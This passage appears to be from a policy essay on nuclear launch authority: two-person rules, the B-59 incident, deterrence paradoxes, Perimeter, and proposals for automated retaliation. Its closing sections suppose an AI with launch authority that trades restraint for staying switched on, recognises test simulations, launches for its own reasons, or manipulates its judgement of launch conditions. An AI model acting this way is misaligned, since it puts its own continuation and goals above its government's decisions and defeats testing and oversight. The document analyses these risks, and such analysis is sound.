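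| Chance that any one officer refuses | Chance that the squadron fails to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | Less than one in a million |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 63% |

Even if half of all launch officers would refuse, a squadron would launch more than a third of the time. The officers would not decide fully independently, since they would have followed the same news and had the same training. They would be more likely to refuse together or comply together than the table implies.

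Aboard a missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a double safe for which each knows only one combination. It holds the sealed codes and the key that fires the missiles. The launch also needs at least some of the navigation, missile and launch control officers. Lewis and Tertrais count four participants, including the captain but not the executive officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived. No other crew can vote to fire a submarine's missiles, so a captain who refused might prevent the launch, which no single officer in a missile squadron could do. Once a missile has left, nobody can recall it or order it to destroy itself, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020).

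A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code, which the people guarding the weapon do not have. The Kennedy administration began installing these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it worried about American weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe. American submarines were the last to get an equivalent, and until 1997 some crews could still physically launch without a code from outside. British submarines rely on people instead of locks. The Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that a launch needs so many of the crew to act together that such locks are not relevant.

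A lock works as a check only if the people beside the weapon do not know the code. Blair, who served in a missile launch centre in the 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, commanders who cared most about the "always" half of the always/never requirement had quietly disabled a safeguard against unauthorized launch.

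These checks establish that an order is genuine and block a launch that the president has not authorised. The duty officer verifies who is speaking, and the crews verify that the message came from the command centre. None of the checks allows anyone to block a valid order because it is unwise, so an order to start an unprovoked war would pass them just as an order to retaliate would.

### Illegal orders and Major Hering's question

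American officers must refuse an illegal order. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without warning to order a strike, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have paused to find out why they were having the conversation. There would be time for this, since no missiles would be on their way.

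The protection is weaker than it sounds because lawyers have already reviewed the options in the black book, so any strike the president picks from it is presumed lawful. That presumption is stronger in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, argues that a strike expected to kill 7 million Russian civilians could be legally proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. He is not very worried about a president becoming irrational in peacetime, but he sees little protection against one who behaves erratically during a war.

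Officers have options short of refusing an order. General John Hyten, another former head of Strategic Command, said he would respond to an illegal order by offering legal alternatives. The Congressional Research Service also thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. An officer who refuses an order that turns out to be legal can be sentenced to up to five years in prison or, in wartime, to death.

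Only a few people near the top of the chain of command know enough to judge a launch order. The crew of a launch centre sees a string of characters that matches a card. The string doesn't show whether an attack is under way or what the president is trying to achieve, and the crew are trained to presume that an authenticated order is lawful.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch missiles when he asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It said launch officers did not need to know the answer, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He lost his appeal, and his Air Force career ended.

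The Air Force had a practical reason for its position. If every launch officer had to be sure the president was sane before turning a key, an enemy could hope that some would refuse, and the American threat to retaliate would lose credibility. Hering's question was still a good one. The armed forces screen launch officers for drug use, heavy drinking and mental illness and remove those who fail, but nobody screens the president, and authentication checks only the identity of the person giving the order.

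In 1974, during the last months of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was worried enough by Nixon's behaviour to tell military commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In January 2021 Milley asked officers in the chain to make sure he was involved if an order came from President Trump. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the authority to block an order, and their subordinates could have ignored them. Knight-Boyle quotes the law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts, who call a safeguard that depends on disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable".

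### Who decides in other states

Most nuclear states also leave the decision to one leader. The table is based on the 2019 survey by Lewis and Tertrais, updated with later changes. "Concur" means that the person must agree, either because the law requires it or because that person holds a code.

| State | Who decides | Who must concur | What is unknown or has changed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody | How senior officers would respond to an unprovoked order |
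| Russia | President, as the 2024 nuclear doctrine restates | Possibly the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Whether a launch needs all three |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody, according to former officials | Britain plans to buy aircraft for American bombs, which would also need the US president's approval |
| France | President | Nobody, though a general on the president's staff reportedly enters a code to authenticate the order | Who would take over in an emergency. France keeps the decision national as it involves allies in exercises |
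| China | Xi Jinping, as chair of the Central Military Commission | Formally, perhaps the commission | Whether other members have a real say. Purges had left one general on it beside Xi by early 2026 |
| India | Prime minister, who chairs a political council | Possibly the national security adviser | Whether the adviser could block an order. A chief of defence staff, a post created after the survey, now gives military advice |
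| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | A consensus of its members, or failing that a majority | How far the army chief now controls the outcome |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister | Nearly everything, as Israel does not acknowledge its weapons |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Nobody known | A 2022 law also provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |

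Pakistan has changed the most. In 2019 its command authority had five civilian ministers and four military members, including a chairman of the joint chiefs who stood above the three services. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 abolished the chairman's post and made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of all the defence forces. It also created a commander for the nuclear forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister still formally chairs the authority. But the army chief now commands the other services and in effect chooses the nuclear commander, so a vote among the authority's members would be a weaker check than it looks.

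The Russian arrangement is harder to interpret. The president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase called a Cheget. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who wrote a standard work on the subject, described the three as preparing the authorisation together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* concludes that the system is meant to prevent one person from issuing the launch command. That could mean that the minister and the general are allowed to refuse, or only that they confirm the president's identity, as a Pentagon duty officer does.

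Such ambiguity is common, because governments use the two-person rule for different purposes. The rule may require two people to turn keys, or it may put an inspector beside the person giving the order. France has a separate "security chain", with its own police unit, to verify that the forces do what the president ordered. China may send one set of orders to its missile units and another to the units that hold the warheads. All these arrangements make it harder for a subordinate to act alone, but a leader whose subordinates obey could still launch. Other people seem to have an actual vote on the decision only in Pakistan and perhaps Israel, and in Russia if the holders of the two other briefcases have a right to refuse.

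### The submarine B-59, October 1962

The best-known case in which the need for a second officer's consent may have prevented a nuclear attack happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy was hunting for the submarines but did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

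On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, in the Atlantic and tried to force it to the surface. They dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades as signals. Washington had told Moscow what these signals would mean, but the submarine's crew apparently never got the message, and the explosions sounded to them like an attack. They had been out of touch with Moscow, their batteries were running down, and the temperature on board had passed 45 degrees Celsius.

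Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, gave the most dramatic account of what followed. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper after an especially loud explosion, said that war might already have broken out above them, and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. In the usual translation, he shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then talked to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and calmed down. B-59 surfaced among the American ships that evening and later slipped away.

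When Orlov's story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that Arkhipov had "saved the world". There is little evidence for the popular version, in which all three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, Savitsky and Maslennikov were in favour, and Arkhipov alone said no. Orlov described a consultation, and did not say that Maslennikov wanted to fire. Some veterans of the mission, including Ryurik Ketov, the captain of one of the other submarines, doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order.

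Arkhipov told a different story in 1997, the year before he died. He said the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on, firing into the sea nearby. He said the captain, Savitsky, could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons. Arkhipov did not claim to have overruled anyone. In a later reconstruction based on veterans' memories, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that an American ship was signalling an apology and called him back.

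The rules for using the nuclear torpedo are also uncertain. The submarines' formal orders reportedly required permission from Moscow, but several captains remembered an admiral telling them before they left that they could use it if an attack had holed the hull. On the other submarines, the captain would have needed the political officer's agreement. On B-59, he may also have needed Arkhipov's, because that senior officer of the brigade happened to be aboard.

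The accounts agree that an exhausted captain had a nuclear weapon, no contact with his superiors and some reason to think he was under attack. The weapon is not known to have had a coded lock controlled from Moscow. The accounts differ on whether Arkhipov voted, argued or noticed a signal lamp. He had no order to authenticate, so he had to judge whether a war had begun and whether firing made sense, and he was in a position to influence the captain. The case supports giving a second informed person a say, although it is too poorly documented to show how often that would work.

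### Whether to end sole authority

In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Critics want someone besides the president to have a say, at least over the first use of nuclear weapons. The University of Maryland's *How to Limit Presidential Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* calls sole authority risky and unnecessary, and cites Nixon as evidence of the risk.

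Defenders of the president's sole authority argue that deterrence needs a decision that is quick and unmistakable. If two people had to agree, an enemy might kill one of them or count on their disagreeing. Defenders also point out that the president is elected, while most of the officials who might check him are not. History offers them some support. Kos and Gibbons found that presidents since Truman were horrified by plans for total nuclear war, asked for smaller options, and sometimes made nuclear threats, but tried to avoid nuclear use. This is encouraging about past presidents but weak evidence about the next one, because the danger lies in a rare kind of president and fifteen administrations are too few to rule one out.

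The need for speed justifies less than its defenders often suggest. It applies when missiles are in the air and the president has minutes to decide. When the president starts the conversation, there is usually time for a second opinion. Most reform proposals are therefore limited to first use:

| Proposal | Who would have a say | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (Markey and Lieu) | Congress, which would have to approve a first strike | May infringe the president's powers as commander in chief, especially once a war has begun |
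| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (Peters) | The defense secretary, who would certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal | Gives an official whom the president appointed something close to a veto |
| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary and the attorney general, except under enemy attack | People could disagree about what counts as being under attack |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Others in the line of succession | One of them might be dead or out of reach |

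The Union of Concerned Scientists' plan would require the consent of the president's successors for a launch. The general objections to a second vote overlook that the next two in line, the vice president and the speaker of the House, have both won elections and that the president can't dismiss either of them. The government already tracks the successors' whereabouts so that one of them can take over in an emergency, and the plan would use the same communications to obtain their consent. It would still face the constitutional problem that Congress might not be able to make a commander in chief's order depend on anyone's consent.

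Other reformers would keep sole authority but change the conditions in which presidents use it. Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and give up the option to launch on warning, so that no president would have to decide in minutes. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems are designed to run all the time and often fail to restart. He also fears that two countries with missiles off alert would race to put them back on during a crisis, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. New missiles could be designed to restart reliably. The risk of a race is more serious, but it matters less to a country whose submarines would survive a first strike.

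None of the proposals in Congress is law. The Congressional Research Service also lists bills to declare a policy of no first use, and one that would require the defense secretary to tell Congress before any nuclear strike ordered without a declaration of war. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Knight-Boyle expects such bills to fail even in favourable political conditions, and thinks no president is likely to limit his own power. She suggests that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and counts this as an argument for abolishing them. But her objections are mostly to rules that would also bind a president under attack, or that would give his own appointees a veto. They are weaker against a rule that would give a second elected official a say over first use alone.

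### What a person adds to a code check

If the people in the chain only compared strings of characters, there would be little reason to keep them, because a computer can do that faster and more reliably than a tired officer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, lists human qualities that he writes machines cannot replicate, including deductive reasoning, an understanding of context, common sense and moral judgement. AI systems can now reason deductively and take a good deal of context into account, so the case for keeping people in the chain should not depend on machines remaining unable to do something.

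A better reason is that people know things nobody thought to put into the procedure. If a president had phoned Kehler unexpectedly, he would first have called his own operations centre to ask what was going on. No rule could list in advance everything that might make such an order suspicious. An AI might notice the same oddities, but the officers relying on it would need grounds to believe it would do so in a situation that had never occurred.

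Hering wanted to know whether he would be right to help kill a very large number of people, and he expected to be answerable for it. This was a question of conscience, not a request for more data about the enemy. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a human must make the first decision to use a nuclear weapon, because nobody has used one in war since 1945 and the consequences of doing so are unknowable. He is less strict about later decisions, and expects that leaders would delegate many of them once a nuclear war had begun.

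Conscience and context are useful only to someone with the power to refuse an order, and all three are unevenly distributed in the American chain of command. The head of Strategic Command has the context and could refuse an order he thought illegal. A missile crew could also refuse, but it would know almost nothing about the reasons for the order, and other crews could outvote it. Replacing the crews with software would save a minute or two at most, and it would remove the small chance that most of a squadron's officers would refuse to turn their keys.

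## Retaliation arranged in advance, by people or by machine

Retaliation would come too late to save anything, so an attacker may hope that the victim's leader would never order it or that the officers would refuse to carry it out. If the leader will do whatever seems best after the warheads land, and not retaliating seems best, the attacker has no reason to fear retaliation.

A government can try to settle the question of retaliation before any attack, by giving orders or by building a machine to carry them out. Philosophers have also asked whether a sane and decent leader could sincerely intend to retaliate at all.

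### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a terrible attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people. Bluffing is too risky because leaks or spies would probably expose it. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. If the attack happened anyway, retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less, but it would clearly be wrong.

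Kavka drew three conclusions, each of which contradicts a common moral belief. First, it is right to form the intention to retaliate, although it would be wrong to act on it, because forming it will probably save millions of lives and probably nobody will ever have to act on it. Second, a rational and good leader cannot form this intention, because people cannot rationally intend to do what they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. Third, such a leader should therefore try to become a worse person, one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives.

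The argument assumes that when the stakes are enormous, consequences outweigh other moral considerations. Kavka limited this assumption to cases with only a small risk of doing something inherently evil, so that people who think some acts are always wrong could accept it. Some would still reject it, such as the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who thought it wrong even to intend a massacre. His view avoids the paradox but may mean letting the attack happen.

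Kavka also described ways to avoid relying on the leader's own will. Strategists had already considered giving control of retaliation to people known to want revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Kavka added a third option, in which the leader deliberately changes their own values so that they will be willing to retaliate later. With a machine, nobody has to become vengeful, but whoever switches it on still accepts the risk that it will carry out a massacre.

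### Gauthier's reply and retreat

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. MacIntosh reconstructs his reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991). People sometimes do better by choosing the most useful disposition and sticking to it than by choosing the most useful act each time. Before an attack, the most useful disposition is a readiness to retaliate, and it is useful only if the person would act on it. On this reasoning, retaliation is rational because it expresses a rational disposition, even though it makes everything worse.

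Mark Vorobej, another philosopher, objected that a readiness to retaliate is the best disposition only while it can still deter. After the attack it can't, and the best disposition is then to hold fire. By Gauthier's own standard, the leader should then drop the intention to retaliate. Because the leader can foresee this, he or she could not rationally form the intention in the first place.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up much of his earlier position. He now thought that carrying out a threat is rational only if the person still expects to be better off than if they had never adopted a policy of making threats. A company that punishes rivals for cutting prices can pass this test, because even if one price war loses money, the policy may have prevented many others. An "apocalyptic threat", which would bring disaster on the person who carried it out, fails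 because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat.

MacIntosh proposed changing the leader's preferences instead. If wanting revenge would protect the country, it is rational for the leader to come to want it, and the leader then has a reason to retaliate. That makes the threat consistent, but it's very close to what Kavka called self-corruption.

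David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka that forming the intention could be right and fulfilling it wrong, since these are two different acts. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear policy, because no leader could know that retaliation would achieve nothing but revenge. After an attack, a president would not know how many weapons the enemy still had, how much of the country would survive, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. A president's sincere intention could therefore be to retaliate only if it seemed right at the time, and Lewis thought this would be enough to deter any enemy.

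| Position | Is it right or rational to intend retaliation? | Is it right or rational to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Yes, though a good and rational person could not do it | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes |
| Vorobej | No | No |
| Gauthier in 1994 | No, if the threat is apocalyptic | No |
| MacIntosh | Yes, after a change of preferences | Yes, after the same change |
| Lewis, on actual policy | Yes, if the intention is to retaliate only when it is right | It might be |

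Lewis gives the best account of why ordinary deterrence works without irrational leaders or automatic retaliation. An attacker would have to be confident that the victim would not fire back, and the history of war gives little reason for such confidence. His argument assumes that someone with authority and working communications survives to make the decision. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by eliminating that person with the first missiles, and most of the arrangements governments have made are meant to make such a plan fail.

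### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a machine that would retaliate automatically, so an enemy could not prevent retaliation by persuading, frightening or killing the people who would order it. A government would spend perhaps $10 billion to bury a device capable of destroying all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

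Kahn did not want anyone to build the doomsday machine. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine meets the first few criteria very well, but nobody could control it, and if deterrence failed it would kill too many people, too automatically. Kahn was arguing against the idea that a more terrible and more certain punishment always makes a better deterrent. He also described a version with a long list of forbidden Soviet acts, any of which would make the computer destroy the world. A machine built to deter a nuclear attack could then be used to dictate an enemy's behaviour in general.

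A doomsday machine deters only enemies who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built one but not yet announced it, so it fails to deter an American attack. The attack triggers the machine, which destroys the world.

The idea has come back in discussions of advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state facing defeat by an AI-equipped rival might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile of nuclear weapons and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate. This would require no missiles or targets, so missile defences could not stop it. But it might not work, because in the usual models smoke from burning cities causes nuclear winter, and explosions in a remote place would not produce that smoke.

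### American pre-delegation

Pre-delegation is advance permission for others to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved the basic authorisation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior American commanders had detailed instructions. These allowed them to use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or a major assault on its forces abroad, if there was no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

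Authority passed to a commander when the conditions applied, and the commander, not a machine, judged whether they did and whether to fire. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to the new president, John F. Kennedy, warned him that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

Some standing orders left commanders little room for judgment. Until 1968, the emergency instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson changed them that October. The old instructions were meant to guarantee retaliation, but they could have turned a smaller war into a nuclear one and brought in a country that had not attacked.

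### British letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy. The captain reportedly must first make a series of checks, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

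The options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the choice to the captain. One person makes the decision, perhaps years in advance, and other people, rather than an automatic system, have to judge whether the moment has come and then carry it out.

British politicians' statements about retaliation show that the credibility problem is real. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself if he had lived. Denis Healey, who would have made the decision in the 1960s if Harold Wilson had been dead, said decades later that he would not have retaliated. The secrecy of the letters protects deterrence from such doubts, because an enemy cannot know whether a letter contains an order to fire. Lewis thought this kind of uncertainty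 was enough to deter.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closer to automation. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, entered service in 1985, when Soviet leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could give an order. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system first had to be switched on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

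If the officers in the bunker decided to retaliate, they would launch command rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The sensors, the communications check and the broadcast were automatic, but people had to switch the system on and launch the command rockets.

Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether a fully automatic version also existed. According to most accounts, designers considered one and the leadership rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who wrote about the command system, told the journalist David Hoffman that an officer in the bunker might well refuse to launch, because half the world would already be in ruins and destroying the other half would make no sense. Yarynich said he would not have launched either.

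Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly make the Soviet threat more credible to Washington. Yarynich thought it was useful for calming Soviet leaders. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. The best argument for such a system is that it lets a leader wait when the warning may be a false alarm, but this works only if leaders trust the system enough to do so.

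The present state of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Neither the commander nor Medvedev made clear what would activate the system now, or whether officers still take the last step.

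### North Korea's 2022 law

Under a law that North Korea adopted in September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The attack does not have to be nuclear or successful. The law looks like a response to South Korea's publicly stated plan to strike the North's leadership in a war.

The law does not define "automatically". The word could refer to a machine or to standing orders for missile commanders, and there is no public evidence of a machine. Under standing orders, an officer who had lost contact with Pyongyang would have to work out whether the cause was an attack on Kim Jong Un, a conventional strike on a telephone exchange, or a broken cable.

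| Arrangement | What happens without a new human decision | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation | Authority passes to commanders under stated conditions | Whether the conditions apply, and usually whether to fire |
| British letters | Nothing | Whether the government has gone, and whether to carry out the letter |
| Perimeter, as usually described | Sensors and a communications check pass authority to the bunker, and the rockets broadcast the order | Whether to switch the system on, and whether to launch the rockets |
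| North Korea's law | The strike itself, if the wording is literal | Unknown |

Apart from the North Korean law, which remains unclear, these arrangements mainly ensure that somebody has the authority to retaliate after the leaders are dead. That person must still decide whether to do so, as the leader would have. Killing the president would not by itself prevent retaliation, but an enemy might still hope that a submarine captain or an officer in a bunker would see no point in firing.

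### Do people believe an automated threat?

In theory, a machine removes that last hope. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver can see that the first can no longer swerve.

Survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions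 stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second also stated that the automated system was on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording, leaving out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

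| Participants | Estimated chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO acts | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
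| Members of parliament | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the politicians, who were still less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer as they would with a person, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The study did not test either explanation. In a sample of 117, nine points is a net change of about ten people.

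An earlier version of the study compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After the vague warning, the politicians put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 34%. An explicit threat raised this to nearly 39%, and automating it added about half a percentage point. On a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin, the explicit threat added 0.39 points and automation a further 0.18. Most of the effect on politicians therefore came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without an automated system.

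The experiment probably overstates what automation would achieve, because participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would be unsure whether the system existed, whether it worked, and whether Putin had kept a hidden way to stop it. The system in the scenario was also meant to protect an invasion, not to retaliate for a destroyed country, so the experiment supports only the narrower worry that automation could help an aggressor.

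### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed an automatic system for the United States in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, and have since renewed the call. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are shrinking the time between a warning and the first explosions, and may leave a president no time to decide. They say an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance could detect an attack, select the response and direct the forces fast enough.

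Few specialists agree. Jack Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said the same year that he favoured AI almost everywhere in the armed forces but hesitated over nuclear command and control. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including relative optimists about automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. Critics point to the lack of data from real nuclear wars, the difficulty of understanding how machine-learning systems reach conclusions, and the speed at which automated errors can spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

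A rough calculation shows how reliable an automatic system would have to be. If the chance of an attack meant to kill the leadership is one in 1,000 each year, and automation would halve it, the system prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if it makes fewer than one mistaken launch in that time. In 1979 and early 1980, alarms led to four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months. At that rate, the system would face more than 5,000 such alarms in 2,000 years and could get only one of them wrong. To be 95% confident that it was this reliable, testers would need about 16,000 realistic trials without a failure. Real alarms are too rare to provide that many trials, and nobody can be sure that simulated ones are realistic.

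These numbers apply to a system that fires on warning. A system that waited for nuclear explosions on American soil, as Perimeter did for explosions on Soviet soil, would avoid most false alarms, because a sunlit cloud or faulty chip cannot cause a nuclear explosion. But waiting gives up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want. The United States can afford to wait because its submarines would survive. Its remaining weakness is that an attack might kill everyone entitled to give the order, and a longer list of successors or tightly limited pre-delegation would address that with less risk than a machine would.

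A state without submarines that could survive a first strike has a stronger reason to automate retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that such a system might launch unless it received a coded message at regular intervals. It could not distinguish a long breakdown in communications from the destruction of the government, so a breakdown alone could start a war.

### When the machine can choose

The argument that machines make threats credible assumes a machine that cannot reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz write that computers "do not care" that using nuclear weapons would be irrational or enormously harmful, unless someone has programmed them to. That is true of Kahn's device, which would simply count explosions and then act. An AI that reasons about its orders can reconsider them, so an enemy could hope, as with a human, that it would decide not to fire.

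Suppose a government gives launch authority to an AI that cares about human life. After an attack, the AI can see that retaliation would kill millions and save nobody, so it has the same reasons to hold fire as Kavka's good leader. Training it to promise retaliation would not help if the promise was insincere. An enemy might also find the AI easier to predict than a human leader, because anyone with a copy could run it through thousands of simulated attacks and count how often it fired.

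The AI's choice would also depend on its theory of rational decision. Some theories developed for AI resemble Gauthier's 1984 position. Under one of them, functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its choice by modelling how it reasons. An AI that reasoned this way might retaliate even though it cared about human life, because a reliable tendency to retaliate would have prevented most attacks. Another AI with the same values might accept Vorobej's objection and hold fire. Knowing that an AI is benevolent would therefore not be enough to predict whether it would retaliate.

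An AI that did not care about human life would have no moral reason not to retaliate, but it might have no reason to retaliate either. The government it served would be gone and could no longer reward it, correct it or switch it off. If the AI wanted to keep operating, the attacker could offer to leave its computers running if it did not retaliate. The fear that nobody can bargain with a computer, which may have swayed the British politicians, would not apply to a computer that could negotiate. The AI might also launch for its own reasons, such as to remove an enemy that threatened it. Those reasons might apply even when its government did not want a war or nobody had attacked.

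A government could try to train an AI to want retaliation for its own sake. This would apply MacIntosh's change of preferences to a machine and spare humans the corruption that Kavka described. The AI would have to want retaliation only after a real attack, but testers could check this only in simulations, which the AI might recognise as simulations. If it valued retaliation too highly, it might conclude too readily that an attack had taken place.

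Uncertainty about the AI's response would still deter enemies to some extent. On Lewis's account, deterrence requires only that they cannot rule out retaliation. But a government that hands the decision to a reasoning AI may know little more than its enemies do about what the AI would decide, whereas a prime minister who writes a letter of last resort knows what is in it.

Designers might try to keep the advantages of both kinds of machine by fixing the rule and using AI only to judge whether its conditions are met. That works if the conditions are simple, but then the AI adds little, since Perimeter could detect explosions and lost communications with 1980s technology. If the rule refers to something harder to recognise, such as an attack that endangers the leadership, the AI has to interpret the evidence. An AI that aimed to prevent retaliation, or to start a war, could then do so through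 its judgement of whether the conditions had been met.

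## AI in warning and advice, and what the human check is worth

An AI without launch authority can still influence a launch decision. If it sorts the sensor readings or drafts the intelligence that reaches the president, it affects what the president believes is happening. Governments usually respond to this concern by promising that a person will check the AI's output. This check is most useful when the person has another way to find out that the AI is wrong.

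### Present and proposed uses

General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan quotes him as adding that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton had said at a conference in 2024 that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These statements of intent do not identify any particular system.

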